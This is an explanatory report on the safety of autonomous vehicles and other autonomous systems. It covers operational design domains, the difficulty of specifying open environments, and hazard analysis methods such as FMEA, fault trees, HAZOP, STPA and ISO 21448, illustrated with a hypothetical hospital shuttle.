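# Unpredictable operating environments and the transfer of critical decisions to autonomous systems as sources of new risk

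## What are autonomous systems, operating domains and hazards?

An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions affecting the physical world without direct human control, for all or part of its task. Driverless taxis, ships that steer themselves, delivery drones and some medical devices are examples, as is the Docklands Light Railway in London, whose trains have run under automatic control for decades. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses the railway to show how the newer systems differ. Barriers keep people off the railway's tracks, a signalling system governs every train movement, and it has a good safety record. A driverless car has no such protection, and its task is less clearly defined. A person driving from York to London decides the details on the way, such as which gap to join, when to let a cyclist go first, and what to do about a lorry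 unloading in the lane. When a machine does the driving, the machine or its designers must make these decisions.

Safety engineering identifies how a machine could hurt someone and makes that harm less likely, ideally before the machine enters use. It works best when engineers know the machine's surroundings and a person can step in if something goes wrong. Engineers can rely less on either condition when autonomous systems operate on public roads, at sea or in hospitals.

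### From sensors to action

Engineers class a driverless vehicle as a cyber-physical system. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the term to systems that join computing, communication, sensing and actuation to physical things to perform functions in which timing matters. In actuation, software moves something through motors, brakes or valves. The system measures its environment, computes, acts, and then measures the environment its action has changed. NIST lists several roles for people, including controlling the system, using it, and being measured and acted upon by it. A pedestrian in front of a driverless vehicle is in the last of these roles, usually without having chosen it.

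McDermid and colleagues divide the loop into four stages: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. For example, a driverless shuttle might carry passengers from a railway station to a hospital at 20 km/h. Its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw measurements, and a stored map adds information about the route. In the understanding stage, software works out where the shuttle is, which shapes are people and which way each is moving. Often no sensor measures the quantity that matters, so software has to derive it. An aircraft's barometer, for instance, measures air pressure, and software derives altitude from that, correcting for temperature and weather. The measurements and derived quantities together make up the world model. The shuttle's software uses this model to select a course of action, such as slowing down or waiting, and the brakes and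 steering carry it out.

McDermid and colleagues propose separate safety analyses for mistakes in the world model and mistakes in the decision. If the software classifies a child as a road sign, the shuttle may drive on even if its decision procedure is excellent. If the software correctly detects an ambulance behind the shuttle but keeps the shuttle in its way, the mistake is in the decision. Misclassification can also be very brief. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) describe a classifier that gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which a person could not tell from the last, it gives 26% for a human and 67% for a road sign. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. At 20 km/h the shuttle travels about 5.6 metres a second, so half a second of misclassification could delay braking by nearly three metres.

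### How much the machine decides

Decision authority, the power to choose an action and carry it out, can lie with a person, with the system or with both. Burton and colleagues describe a spectrum. At the lower end are advisory systems, which do some or most of the deciding but leave the action to a person. One example is AI Clinician, an experimental system for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 variables from the electronic record to place a patient in one of 750 states. It then recommends one of 25 dose combinations, made up of five levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A doctor can reject any recommendation. At the upper end, people delegate both the decision and the action, as the operator of the hospital shuttle does.

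For road vehicles the usual scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sets out six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Three of them matter most here:

- At Level 2, partial automation, the vehicle steers and controls its speed for sustained periods while the driver supervises and remains responsible.
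- At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving under set conditions, for instance on certain stretches of motorway, but a person must be available to take over if it fails or reaches the limit of those conditions.
- At Level 4, high automation, the system does all the driving under set conditions and also copes with its own failures, so that it needs no driver in reserve.

Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, places the cars of Waymo, the American robotaxi company, at Level 4.

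The levels describe what the designers expect of each party, which may not be what happens. SAE International says that a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". A Level 2 label is therefore no evidence that anyone is watching. Rules on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, permit the driver to disengage only at Levels 3 to 5. The reasoning is that only those systems can manage every situation "reasonably expected" within their design conditions without the driver's help, a standard that depends heavily on who decides what to expect.

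### Where the machine works

The conditions for which the maker says it designed the system are called the operational design domain (ODD). The operating domain is the set of conditions the system actually meets in use, including places, weather, people, objects, rules and the changes in all of these. The shuttle's ODD might be three kilometres of mapped road, in daylight, without snow. Its operating domain will eventually include a burst water main, a carnival procession and a police officer waving traffic onto the pavement. McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a system always stays inside its intended domain, so their method includes a step on keeping it safe outside, where handing control back to a person may be impracticable or unethical.

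How much the two domains differ depends on how much of the surroundings somebody controls. A welding robot in a factory can stand inside a fence with a gate that cuts the power when it opens. Its engineers can list nearly everything that will be inside the fence with it, including the parts, the fixtures, the tool and the occasional maintenance worker who has switched the robot off. The same principle applies to the Docklands trains, which have a far longer fence. Manufacturers remove the fence for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, and this lengthens the list of what the robot may encounter. For a car in a city, the list has no natural end. Engineers call such surroundings an open context, meaning an operating domain too varied and changeable for anyone to specify completely at design time.

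A driverless taxi combines open surroundings with decisions made by a machine. The metro also leaves the driving to a machine, but its surroundings are closed, and its safety record is good. Its barriers may not fully explain that record, because a train's task is also much simpler. A train cannot steer and only has to decide when to go and when to stop. In ordinary city traffic, the surroundings are open but people make the decisions. Their bad decisions cause many crashes, though people can also interpret scenes that no designer listed.

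### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, defines a hazard broadly as a potential source of harm. For a machine that moves and decides, it is more useful to define a hazard narrowly, as a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. The shuttle's failure to brake for objects in its path is a hazard, even though it causes no harm on an empty road. Risk, according to Electropedia's *risk* (2013), combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. Residual risk is what remains after people have taken all their measures to reduce risk, and for a vehicle in traffic it is never zero.

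The probability half of risk breaks down further:

*rate of harm = rate of the hazard × chance that someone is in the way × chance that nobody prevents the harm in time*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shuttle fails to register an object ahead once in 10,000 km. On its quiet route, the object is a person one time in a hundred, and an attendant on board brakes in time in nine cases out of ten. The shuttle then hits someone about once in 10 million km. Without the attendant, it hits someone about once in a million km. If it then moves to a busy shopping street, where the object is a person one time in ten, the rate becomes once in 100,000 km. The rate of harm has risen a hundredfold with no change to the shuttle's software. Transferring the braking decision from the attendant to the machine raised it tenfold, and the change of surroundings raised it tenfold again. In practice the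 two factors would interact, since an attendant might well do worse in a crowd. The calculation is also possible only because somebody had already thought of the hazard.

The later steps of the safety process depend on hazard identification. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* lists eight elements of that process. Engineers document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risk of each, identify measures against it, reduce the risk and verify the reduction. Someone with the authority to do so then accepts the remaining risk, and the project manages it for the rest of the system's life. A hazard missed at the second step gets no risk estimate, no countermeasure and no test. The official figure for residual risk also omits it, so an incomplete list of hazards makes a system look safer than it is.

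According to conference slides from the NDIA, the US defence industry's association, the American military standard requires engineers looking for hazards to examine hardware, software, the interfaces with people, the intended use and the operational environment, along with accident data and lessons from similar older systems. With an autonomous system, the environment may be impossible to describe in full, the interface with a human operator may have disappeared, and the accident records of older vehicles describe the mistakes of human drivers. McDermid and colleagues conclude that for many autonomous systems engineers can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario, which leaves open whether they have enough scenarios.

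The results of all this work go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It starts from a broad claim, breaks it into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. For the shuttle, a narrow claim might be that it stops for pedestrians on the hospital route in daylight, supported by test results and an analysis of sensor faults. One of the opening claims in McDermid and colleagues' template is that the developers have defined the scope of safe operation completely and correctly. An engineer can defend the claim of completeness for a fenced cell, but for a city street it is the hardest part of the argument to defend.

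In 2019 Burton and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on how to structure a compelling safety case for highly automated driving. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they must also keep monitoring performance on the road, and the systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

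### Three root causes of new risk

The claim under examination comes from Burton and colleagues, a group of engineers, a doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher. They name three root causes behind the new risks of autonomous systems:

- the complexity and unpredictability of the operating domain;
- the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself, which may learn, change in use and reach its outputs in ways that even experts cannot explain;
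- the increasing transfer of decisions from people to the system, including decisions that used to call for interpretation, ethical judgement and a sense of what the law requires.

In their account, these causes create a semantic gap between people's intentions for a system and its specification, as well as gaps in moral responsibility and legal liability.

Their case rests on conceptual analysis and two worked examples, urban driving and AI Clinician. It explains why one should expect new risk but doesn't measure how much there is, and they acknowledge in the same paper that automated driving could make roads significantly safer. McDermid and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, think the most fundamental problem is that machines make decisions without a person's understanding of context. They consider machine learning a secondary cause, though a very important one.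 They also insist that established safety methods need to be supplemented, not replaced.

The operating domain and the transfer of decisions should be studied together because each makes the other worse. Burton and colleagues point out that without a backup driver, the specification must define what the vehicle does in every situation, even when it cannot reach a completely safe state. In an open context, nobody can list every situation. This report focuses on these two causes and considers the unpredictability of the system itself only where it changes the conclusions, as when a learned classifier fails in a scene that a human driver would have handled easily.

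## Why can the operating environment not be fully specified in advance?

A city street holds more at any one moment than anyone can write down, and next year it will hold something different. Burton and colleagues include both this variety and this change in their definition of an open context. Extra effort helps much more with variety than with change. A team with ten times the staff can list many more kinds of vehicle, but it still cannot list those that nobody has invented yet.

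### Variety at one moment

Suppose a team describes the road used by the hospital shuttle with 12 attributes, such as rainfall, light, road surface, junction type and number of pedestrians, and allows each attribute five values. The number of different combinations is

*5¹² = 244,140,625*

If an operating environment is described by twelve attributes with five possible values each, there are about 244 million combinations to test. A simulator running one test a second would take nearly eight years to test them all. Adding a thirteenth attribute with five values would increase that to almost 39 years.

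Testers therefore usually cover only some of the possible combinations. In pairwise testing, they choose tests so that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of each other attribute. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,650 combinations to cover. Each test covers 66 of them, so at least 25 tests are needed, and in practice a few dozen are enough. But there are 27,500 combinations of three values, and 40 tests cover at most 8,800 of them, or just under a third.

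Pairwise testing is efficient when a fault needs only one or two conditions to appear, such as low sun blinding a camera. It can miss a fault that needs at least four, such as low sun, a wet road, and a cyclist coming out from behind a van. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) consider complex interactions between the surroundings and the state of the system difficult, if not impossible, to predict.

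The figure of 244 million is only a rough guide to the size of the problem. Some combinations are impossible, such as snow at 30°C, and many make no difference to safety. But five values describe rainfall only crudely, and a list of attributes captures a single moment. Two scenes with identical attributes can end differently because the cyclist looks over her shoulder in one of them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls it impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and notes that conventional testing must also cover all the essential cases. The car industry has long done this with classification trees, which divide the possible inputs into classes and subclasses, but the paper argues that driving domains are too complex for tree-like structures.

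However the team chooses its tests, they won't cover an attribute missing from the list. If the 12 attributes leave out standing water, the shuttle could pass all 244 million tests and the team still wouldn't know how it behaves in a flood.

Osborne and Hawkins argue in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that the description needs to include only what matters for safety. They reject classifying every conceivable object by size, colour, texture and so on, because it gives the analyst too much detail and encourages designers to add capabilities nobody needs. They would start with coarse entries, such as moving objects and fixed objects, and add detail when the safety analysis requires it. Moisture, one of their examples, might matter as water on the floor or as droplets on a lens, and a robot's designers cannot tell which until they have chosen its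 tyres and camera.

This makes the work manageable but somewhat circular. The description is complete only if the safety analysis has identified everything that matters, and the analysis starts from the description. Osborne and Hawkins address this by repeating the cycle as the design matures, though they still expect the system to leave the modelled domain sometimes.

### Change over time

Some changes happen within a single trip, as when rain starts or a road crew puts out cones, while others take years. Burton and colleagues expect new forms of transport to appear in cities, and they expect people to behave differently once highly automated vehicles are common.

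Changes in people's behaviour are especially hard to specify in advance because the vehicle itself can cause them. If pedestrians on the hospital route learn that the shuttle always stops, more of them may step out in front of it. The shuttle would then encounter people in its path more often than the original risk estimate assumed. A survey before the launch could not measure this behaviour because it would not exist yet.

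### How engineers write an operational design domain

The main international standard for describing an ODD is ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023). It provides a hierarchical vocabulary with three main branches. The shuttle entries in this table are illustrative.

| Branch | Some of the attributes under it | Possible entry for the hospital shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Zones, drivable area, junctions, special and temporary structures | The mapped route, with no roundabouts |
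| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light, connectivity | Daylight, light rain at most, no snow |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, the vehicle itself | Pedestrians, cyclists and cars; shuttle speed up to 20 km/h |

Each branch divides further. Drivable area, for instance, splits into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. The British specification that preceded the standard, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), includes entries as specific as school zones and places where tall buildings block the positioning signal. Entries can also depend on one another. In Khastgir's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 mph when it is dry but only 40 mph in rain. A short description can still cover many conditions, because a general attribute includes everything beneath it. A developer who writes "junctions"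 without further detail commits the vehicle to every type of junction in the hierarchy.

A computer needs a description of an operational design domain (ODD) in a stricter format than a person does. In April 2025, ASAM, an association that sets standards for automotive development and testing, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a format for writing an ODD as a file that simulators and test tools can read (ASAM, 2025). Shakeri (2024), of the German Aerospace Center, notes that OpenODD is not meant to add another vocabulary. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Volkswagen's affiliate MOIA America is among those implementing it.

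Anyone writing an OpenODD file has to decide how to treat conditions the file doesn't mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two options. Restrictive mode excludes these conditions from the operational design domain, and permissive mode includes them. If a shuttle's file doesn't mention hail, the shuttle must stay out of hail in restrictive mode and must cope with it in permissive mode.

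With either option, the file can place every attribute in the vocabulary inside or outside the domain. According to an earlier ASAM concept paper, an ODD can be complete relative to a chosen vocabulary, but the vocabulary can never be exhaustive because the context is open. The standard list has already needed additions. The scope of the later British guide to ISO 34503, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

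### Why the written domain and the real one differ

Besides the operational design domain (ODD), ISO defines the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where people expect the system to work, and the current operational domain, which is the set of conditions around it at a given moment. The manufacturer normally writes the ODD, but a city council buying a shuttle service may write its own requirements for the streets in question, and the two documents may differ. ISO notes that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD, but also that the ODD of a system operating there can generally be expected to include the whole target domain. These statements are easiest to reconcile if the first describes what often happens and the second describes what ought to happen.

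Both documents are descriptions, and either can become inaccurate when the street changes. The shuttle's maker and the council might agree on every entry in spring, but by winter the hospital could have opened a temporary car park, with visitors crossing the road where there used to be a hedge. The documents would then be out of date even though nobody made a mistake when signing them. ASAM's concept paper nevertheless requires an ODD definition to remain valid throughout the vehicle's life, which is difficult when the city keeps changing.

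ISO concedes that in all practical cases the operational design domain (ODD) will leave out part of the target domain. Inconsistent definitions of the term add to the problem. Osborne and Hawkins list six from the literature, including one that covers everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road and another that covers only the domain in which it can operate safely. An engineer using the first definition and a buyer using the second could read the same document and reach opposite conclusions about whether the shuttle can handle a flooded road.

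### The semantic gap

The facts above lead to the semantic gap between what people intend a system to do and what its explicit specification requires. People intend the shuttle, roughly, to get patients to the hospital without hurting anyone, in every situation, including those nobody has pictured. The specification is a finite text, written on a certain date using a fixed set of attributes. It leaves out some existing situations because the environment is varied, and some later ones because the environment changes. In those situations people would still prefer some behaviours to others, but the specification either doesn't cover the choice or requires the wrong behaviour.

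A specification can also differ from what its designers meant in ordinary situations. Suppose it tells the shuttle to give way to anyone standing at a pedestrian crossing, and two nurses stop beside the crossing to chat. The shuttle would wait for them, although the designers meant it to give way to people who want to cross. A human driver would see at once that the nurses don't want to cross and drive on, perhaps after a glance at their faces.

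Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains what changes when the driver goes. In a traditional control system, engineers can put limits on the environment, such as a range of temperatures or speeds, and people give the system a finite set of well-defined commands. People also interpret the situation and turn broad goals into those commands. An autonomous system has to do this interpretation itself, so its designers face an environment and a set of goals that are both hard to bound. (Pinto uses "semantic gap" more narrowly, for the distance between sensor readings and what they mean.)

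The derivation shows that the gap exists but not how dangerous it is. In many situations the specification leaves out, slowing down and keeping clear is enough.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Burton and McDermid classify uncertainty by how much engineers can say about it:

- **Statistical uncertainty** is uncertainty that they can express as a probability. Observers on the hospital route could count how many pedestrians step out without looking and attach a margin of error to the result.
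- **Scenario uncertainty** concerns plausible situations that they can describe but have no statistics for. A burst water main might flood the route, for example, though nobody knows how often this would happen or how deep the water would be.
- **Ontological uncertainty** is complete ignorance of something relevant, so that nobody realises the description lacks it. An example can only come from hindsight. Engineers who finished their list before electric scooters reached the city would have had no entry for an adult standing upright and moving along the cycle lane at 25 km/h.

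The same fact can move from one category to another. Once somebody notices the scooters, engineers can write scenarios about them, and after a year of counting they can estimate how often they appear. Burton and McDermid say that resolving ontological uncertainty requires measures from outside the system. Here, a person has to see the scooter and recognise that the list does not cover it.

Engineers are good at handling statistical uncertainty. Pinto describes aircraft that carry two or three sensors for a critical quantity and use a voting scheme to decide which reading to trust, as well as methods for calculating the longest time a program could take to run. These methods work on variables that the designers have already identified. An extra rain sensor makes rain measurements more reliable, but it doesn't help the designers discover that they should also have been measuring ice.

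### Why machine learning moves the problem

Nobody has written a satisfactory set of rules for picking out pedestrians in camera images, so engineers train a machine-learning model on labelled pictures instead. The model can then recognise people who look unlike anyone in those pictures. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as giving the model the task of inferring its own intended function. Designers may do this because the environment is too complex to formalise, or because people perform the task with knowledge they cannot put into words.

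Burton and colleagues see a "no free lunch" effect here. Engineers no longer have to write the rule, but someone still has to show that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. That requires test scenes with agreed right answers, and grounds for believing that the scenes are varied enough. According to Burton and McDermid, engineers judge the completeness of training and test data against a model of the ODD, so the check misses anything the model leaves out. For example, if the description of the hospital route doesn't mention people on crutches, nobody will ask whether the data contain enough of them.

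Even if a system drives very well, its success in the scenes its makers thought to test is limited evidence about how it will handle others. A more capable model may handle many unlisted scenes correctly, perhaps more reliably than hand-written rules would, but its makers would still have to find out which scenes it gets wrong.

### A warehouse robot, a ship and a robotaxi

INSYTE is a framework for comparing AI systems across industries. It has eight dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5, and four are relevant here. Environmental diversity covers the number of types of element in the surroundings, such as objects, people, physical conditions and rules, and the interactions between them. Environmental dynamism covers how often, how fast and how much these change. The other two are independence from intervention, which rises as the system needs less human help, and independence from oversight,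 which rises as people monitor it less closely.

The scores below are an illustrative reading of the level descriptions by Porter and colleagues, who publish no scores for these three machines. The machines are a robot in a fenced storage area, a crewless cargo ship on an ocean crossing with a control centre on shore, and a robotaxi that can call a remote assistant.

| Dimension | Warehouse robot | Ship | Robotaxi |
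|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental diversity | 2: few types of element, few interactions | 3: many types of element, few interactions | 5: no limit on either |
| Environmental dynamism | 2: moderate speed, small changes | 4: mostly slow, but storms are large changes | 5: frequent, fast and large changes |
| Independence from intervention | 3: minimal help, for extended operation | 3: minimal help, for extended operation | 4: occasional help only |
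| Independence from oversight | 2: people check when the robot reports a problem | 1: people check regularly | 2: people check when the car reports a problem |

The robotaxi and the warehouse robot have the same score for oversight and nearly the same for intervention, so the difference between them comes from their surroundings. A warehouse robot can usually detect a problem because its designers could list most of the problems it might have. The robotaxi may drive into a situation that neither it nor its designers would recognise as a reason to ask for help.

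One of Porter and colleagues' own examples, a system for negotiating urban junctions, reverses the robotaxi's pattern. They give it the top score for both environmental dimensions, but only 1 for independence from intervention and 0 for independence from oversight. It faces much the same streets as the robotaxi, but people watch it continuously because it is at an early stage of development.

A written description of a ship's operating conditions may also cover the people involved. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites work by Rødseth and colleagues on an "operational envelope" for ships, which extends the operational design domain (ODD) to include the capabilities of human operators and the available fallbacks. This suits a vessel that usually has time to wait for an answer from shore.

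The scores are too coarse to capture that time. A storm alone puts the ship at level 4 for dynamism, although a forecast may give its operators hours of warning. Porter and colleagues give three versions of a solar farm inspection robot a 5 for dynamism, the same score as the junction system, because the people, wildlife and light conditions around the robot can change quickly. A more serious limitation here is that the environmental dimensions count only what the system can perceive, so a danger its sensors cannot detect doesn't raise its score. Fifteen of the 16 people who evaluated the framework saw a potential use for it in their work, but the evaluation did not examine whether systems with higher scores have more accidents.

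### Restricting the domain

Makers avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the machine in a small, simple domain. Burton and colleagues cite Level 3 motorway systems that work only in certain weather conditions and do not overtake. Level 4 systems in cities stay within areas for which their makers have detailed maps and test data.

If the shuttle's maker cuts each of the 12 attributes from five values to two, the number of combinations falls from 244 million to 4,096, which the simulator can run in little more than an hour. But these limits also make the shuttle less useful. If it stays in the depot when it snows, patients can't ride it on the days when they may find it hardest to walk.

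However, restriction works only on attributes that somebody has listed. Keeping the shuttle on a mapped route doesn't control what it encounters there, such as a fallen mattress. Conditions can also change during a trip. If the ODD excludes snow and snow starts when the shuttle is halfway to the hospital, the shuttle is outside its ODD even though it is still on its route.

The system therefore has to detect the boundary of its operational design domain (ODD) as it drives. Khastgir's specification requires it to monitor both itself and the attributes of its ODD, and ISO calls for objective boundaries and a fallback manoeuvre when the system is outside them. ISO 34503 does not cover how to do the monitoring. The system can sometimes continue instead of stopping. Osborne and Hawkins propose a reduced domain in which it drives under tighter restrictions, for example after a sensor fault, worsening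 weather or both.

Detecting the boundary of the ODD is a perception task, and the system can miss an exit or raise a false alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shuttle makes 10,000 trips and conditions leave its ODD on 100 of them. Its monitor detects 95 of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other trips. The shuttle then continues outside its ODD five times and stops needlessly 198 times, about twice as often as it stops for good reason. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the needless stops but increase the number of missed exits. Heavy rain makes detection harder because it can degrade the cameras the system uses to judge how heavy the rain is.

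An unlisted condition is harder to detect than heavy rain. Restrictive mode formally excludes it, but the vehicle has no sensor for unlisted conditions in general. General caution partly helps. Osborne and Hawkins point out that at first a system may only need to detect objects and keep a safe distance from them, without classifying them. That would deal with the mattress even if nobody had listed mattresses. This approach fails when the danger doesn't look like an obstacle. A flooded dip may resemble an ordinary wet road, and a handwritten sign may reverse the direction of a one-way street. The shuttle could continue at its normal speed in either case, while its monitor still reports that it is inside its ODD.

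## How do engineers search for hazards, and what do they miss?

Engineers can prepare the hospital shuttle for a flooded dip or a handwritten road sign only if somebody thinks of it first. They have several systematic methods for finding such hazards, and one case is enough to compare them. The shuttle is approaching a pedestrian crossing at 20 km/h, and a woman is about to step into the road. The shuttle's parts include a camera, a lidar, a planner (the software that makes the decisions) and a brake controller. If the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s² after half a second of processing, it needs about 8 metres to stop.

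### Starting from a broken part

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the design part by part and ask how each part could fail, what would follow, and whether anyone would notice. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes the method as mainly semi-quantitative, because the team scores each failure for probability, significance and detectability and combines the scores into a risk priority number. With invented scores, a lidar motor that seizes might get 5 for significance, 2 for probability and 2 for detectability, since the software immediately detects that the measurements have stopped. This gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20. A brake valve that sticks slightly and gives no warning might get 5 × 2 × 4 = 40, so the team would deal with the valve first. The risk priority number only ranks failures and is not a probability.

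Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. Engineers pick an event they want to avoid, such as "the shuttle does not brake for a person on the crossing", and work back to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. Here the event happens if the brakes fail, OR the planner's computer fails, OR the camera AND the lidar both fail. Suppose that in any hour the brakes and the computer each fail with a probability of one in a million, and each sensor with a probability of one in a thousand. The total is approximately

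*10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) = 3 × 10⁻⁶*

The multiplication is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Dense fog can blind both at once, so the chance of losing both is at least the chance of such fog, which is probably far higher than one in a million. Fog also doesn't break the camera, so it may not appear on the camera's FMEA sheet, which would list faults such as a cracked lens or a cut cable.

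Suppose next that the air is clear and every part works as designed. The woman is pushing a tall laundry trolley, the classifier takes her and the trolley together for a parked cart, and the planner drives on because parked carts don't move into the road. An analyst could write "classifier mistakes a person for a cart" into an FMEA sheet or a fault tree as though it were a fault. But a list of parts gives the analyst little reason to think of that mistake, and none to think of the trolley that leads to it. For this reason, Burton and McDermid consider FMEA and fault trees no longer sufficient, although ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, recommends both. McDermid and colleagues still include classical FMEA in their process for the failures it suits.

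### Guide words

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for ways a system could depart from what its designers intended. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes the method as widely used in the process industries and very labour-intensive. In a chemical plant, the team might combine the flow through a pipe with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". In the shuttle, the equivalent of the flow is the information about the woman that passes from the perception software to the planner.

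| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The planner receives no pedestrian | The shuttle drives on |
| More | The reported distance is 3 metres too long | It brakes too late |
| Reverse | The reported walking direction is backwards | The planner expects her to leave the road |
| As well as | A second, non-existent pedestrian appears | The shuttle stops for nobody |
| Other than | The report describes a parked cart | The shuttle drives on |
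| Late | The report arrives another half a second late | It travels 2.8 metres further before braking |

The misread trolley now has its own row, under "other than", and the team did not have to assume a broken part to list it. The team still has to work out what could make the software report a cart, and may never mention laundry if no one on it knows the hospital. McDermid and colleagues' modified HAZOP for perception helps with this by using deviations that reflect the limits of sensors, including impairment by the environment, and the typical errors of machine-learning models.

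### Control loops

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) came out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is based on the idea that accidents can come from "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed" (STPA handbook, quoted in Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*).

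The analysis has four steps. First, engineers define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the shuttle, a loss is an injury, and a hazard is that the shuttle gets too close to a person while moving. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and components command which others and what feedback they receive. The planner, for example, commands the brake controller and receives the wheel speed. Above the planner there may be a control room whose staff can tell the shuttle to hold or proceed. Third, the engineers consider four ways each command in the diagram could be unsafe.

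| How the command is unsafe | Braking command at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Missing | The planner does not command braking while the woman is on the crossing |
| Given when it causes a hazard | It commands hard braking at an empty crossing with a bus close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It commands braking 5 metres from the woman, when the shuttle needs 8 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases the brakes after the woman has passed, while her child is still crossing |

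The fourth step is to find out how each of these could happen. The planner might release the brakes too soon because the tracking software has merged the woman and her child into one object, and that object has reached the pavement. Or someone in the control room might tell the shuttle to proceed after looking at video that is two seconds old. In both cases, every part works as designed.

This thoroughness takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that analysing a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Companies can combine methods. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company drew on fault trees, FMEA and STPA, found STPA important for complex systems, and also developed its own method for the software that governs the car's behaviour.

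### Hazards without a fault

The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm done by a vehicle that works as built. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a system deviates from its specified behaviour, and ISO 21448 adds those that arise from functional insufficiencies. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides these insufficiencies into incomplete requirements and technical limitations. ISO 21448 defines "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from these insufficiencies.

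The shuttle could have an insufficiency of specification if its rule is to give way to people on the crossing but doesn't cover people who cut the corner a metre outside it. The classifier's weakness with people behind large objects is a performance insufficiency. Other examples, from *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), are the limited range of a front radar and the limited strength of a steering system. Neither kind does any harm until a triggering condition exposes it, so the classifier may have had its weakness for two years before the laundry trolley arrived.

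ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples are again for the shuttle.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in good light and the shuttle stops | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers know it does |
| Unknown | Area 4: a brass band fills the crossing, which nobody listed, and the shuttle stops anyway | Area 3: the laundry trolley, before anyone has thought of it |

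*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the process in order. Engineers identify hazards from the specification, then search for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. They test the known hazardous scenarios, show that the residual risk from unknown ones meets an agreed criterion, and finally argue for release. When they discover an area 3 scenario, they reclassify it as area 2 and can then change the design or restrict the shuttle's operation.

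Counting these moves does not show how much risk has been reduced. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Five hundred scenarios that each occur once a century add up to five events a year, while a single scenario, such as a laundry trolley crossing every weekday, produces about 260.

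STPA can identify the triggering conditions. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German analysis of driving automation, it produced 103 causal scenarios, 55 of them possibly connected to triggering conditions. The other 48 were mainly faults and breakdowns in control units or communication networks, which fall under ISO 26262. One search therefore produced results for both standards, but they had to be sorted afterwards.

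Burton and McDermid object that ISO 21448 does not explain how to set a numerical criterion for deciding that few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. In their view, some will inevitably remain in a complex system, and the standard gives no help with making a vehicle resilient to them. It is also difficult to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low.

### Working through the shuttle's decisions

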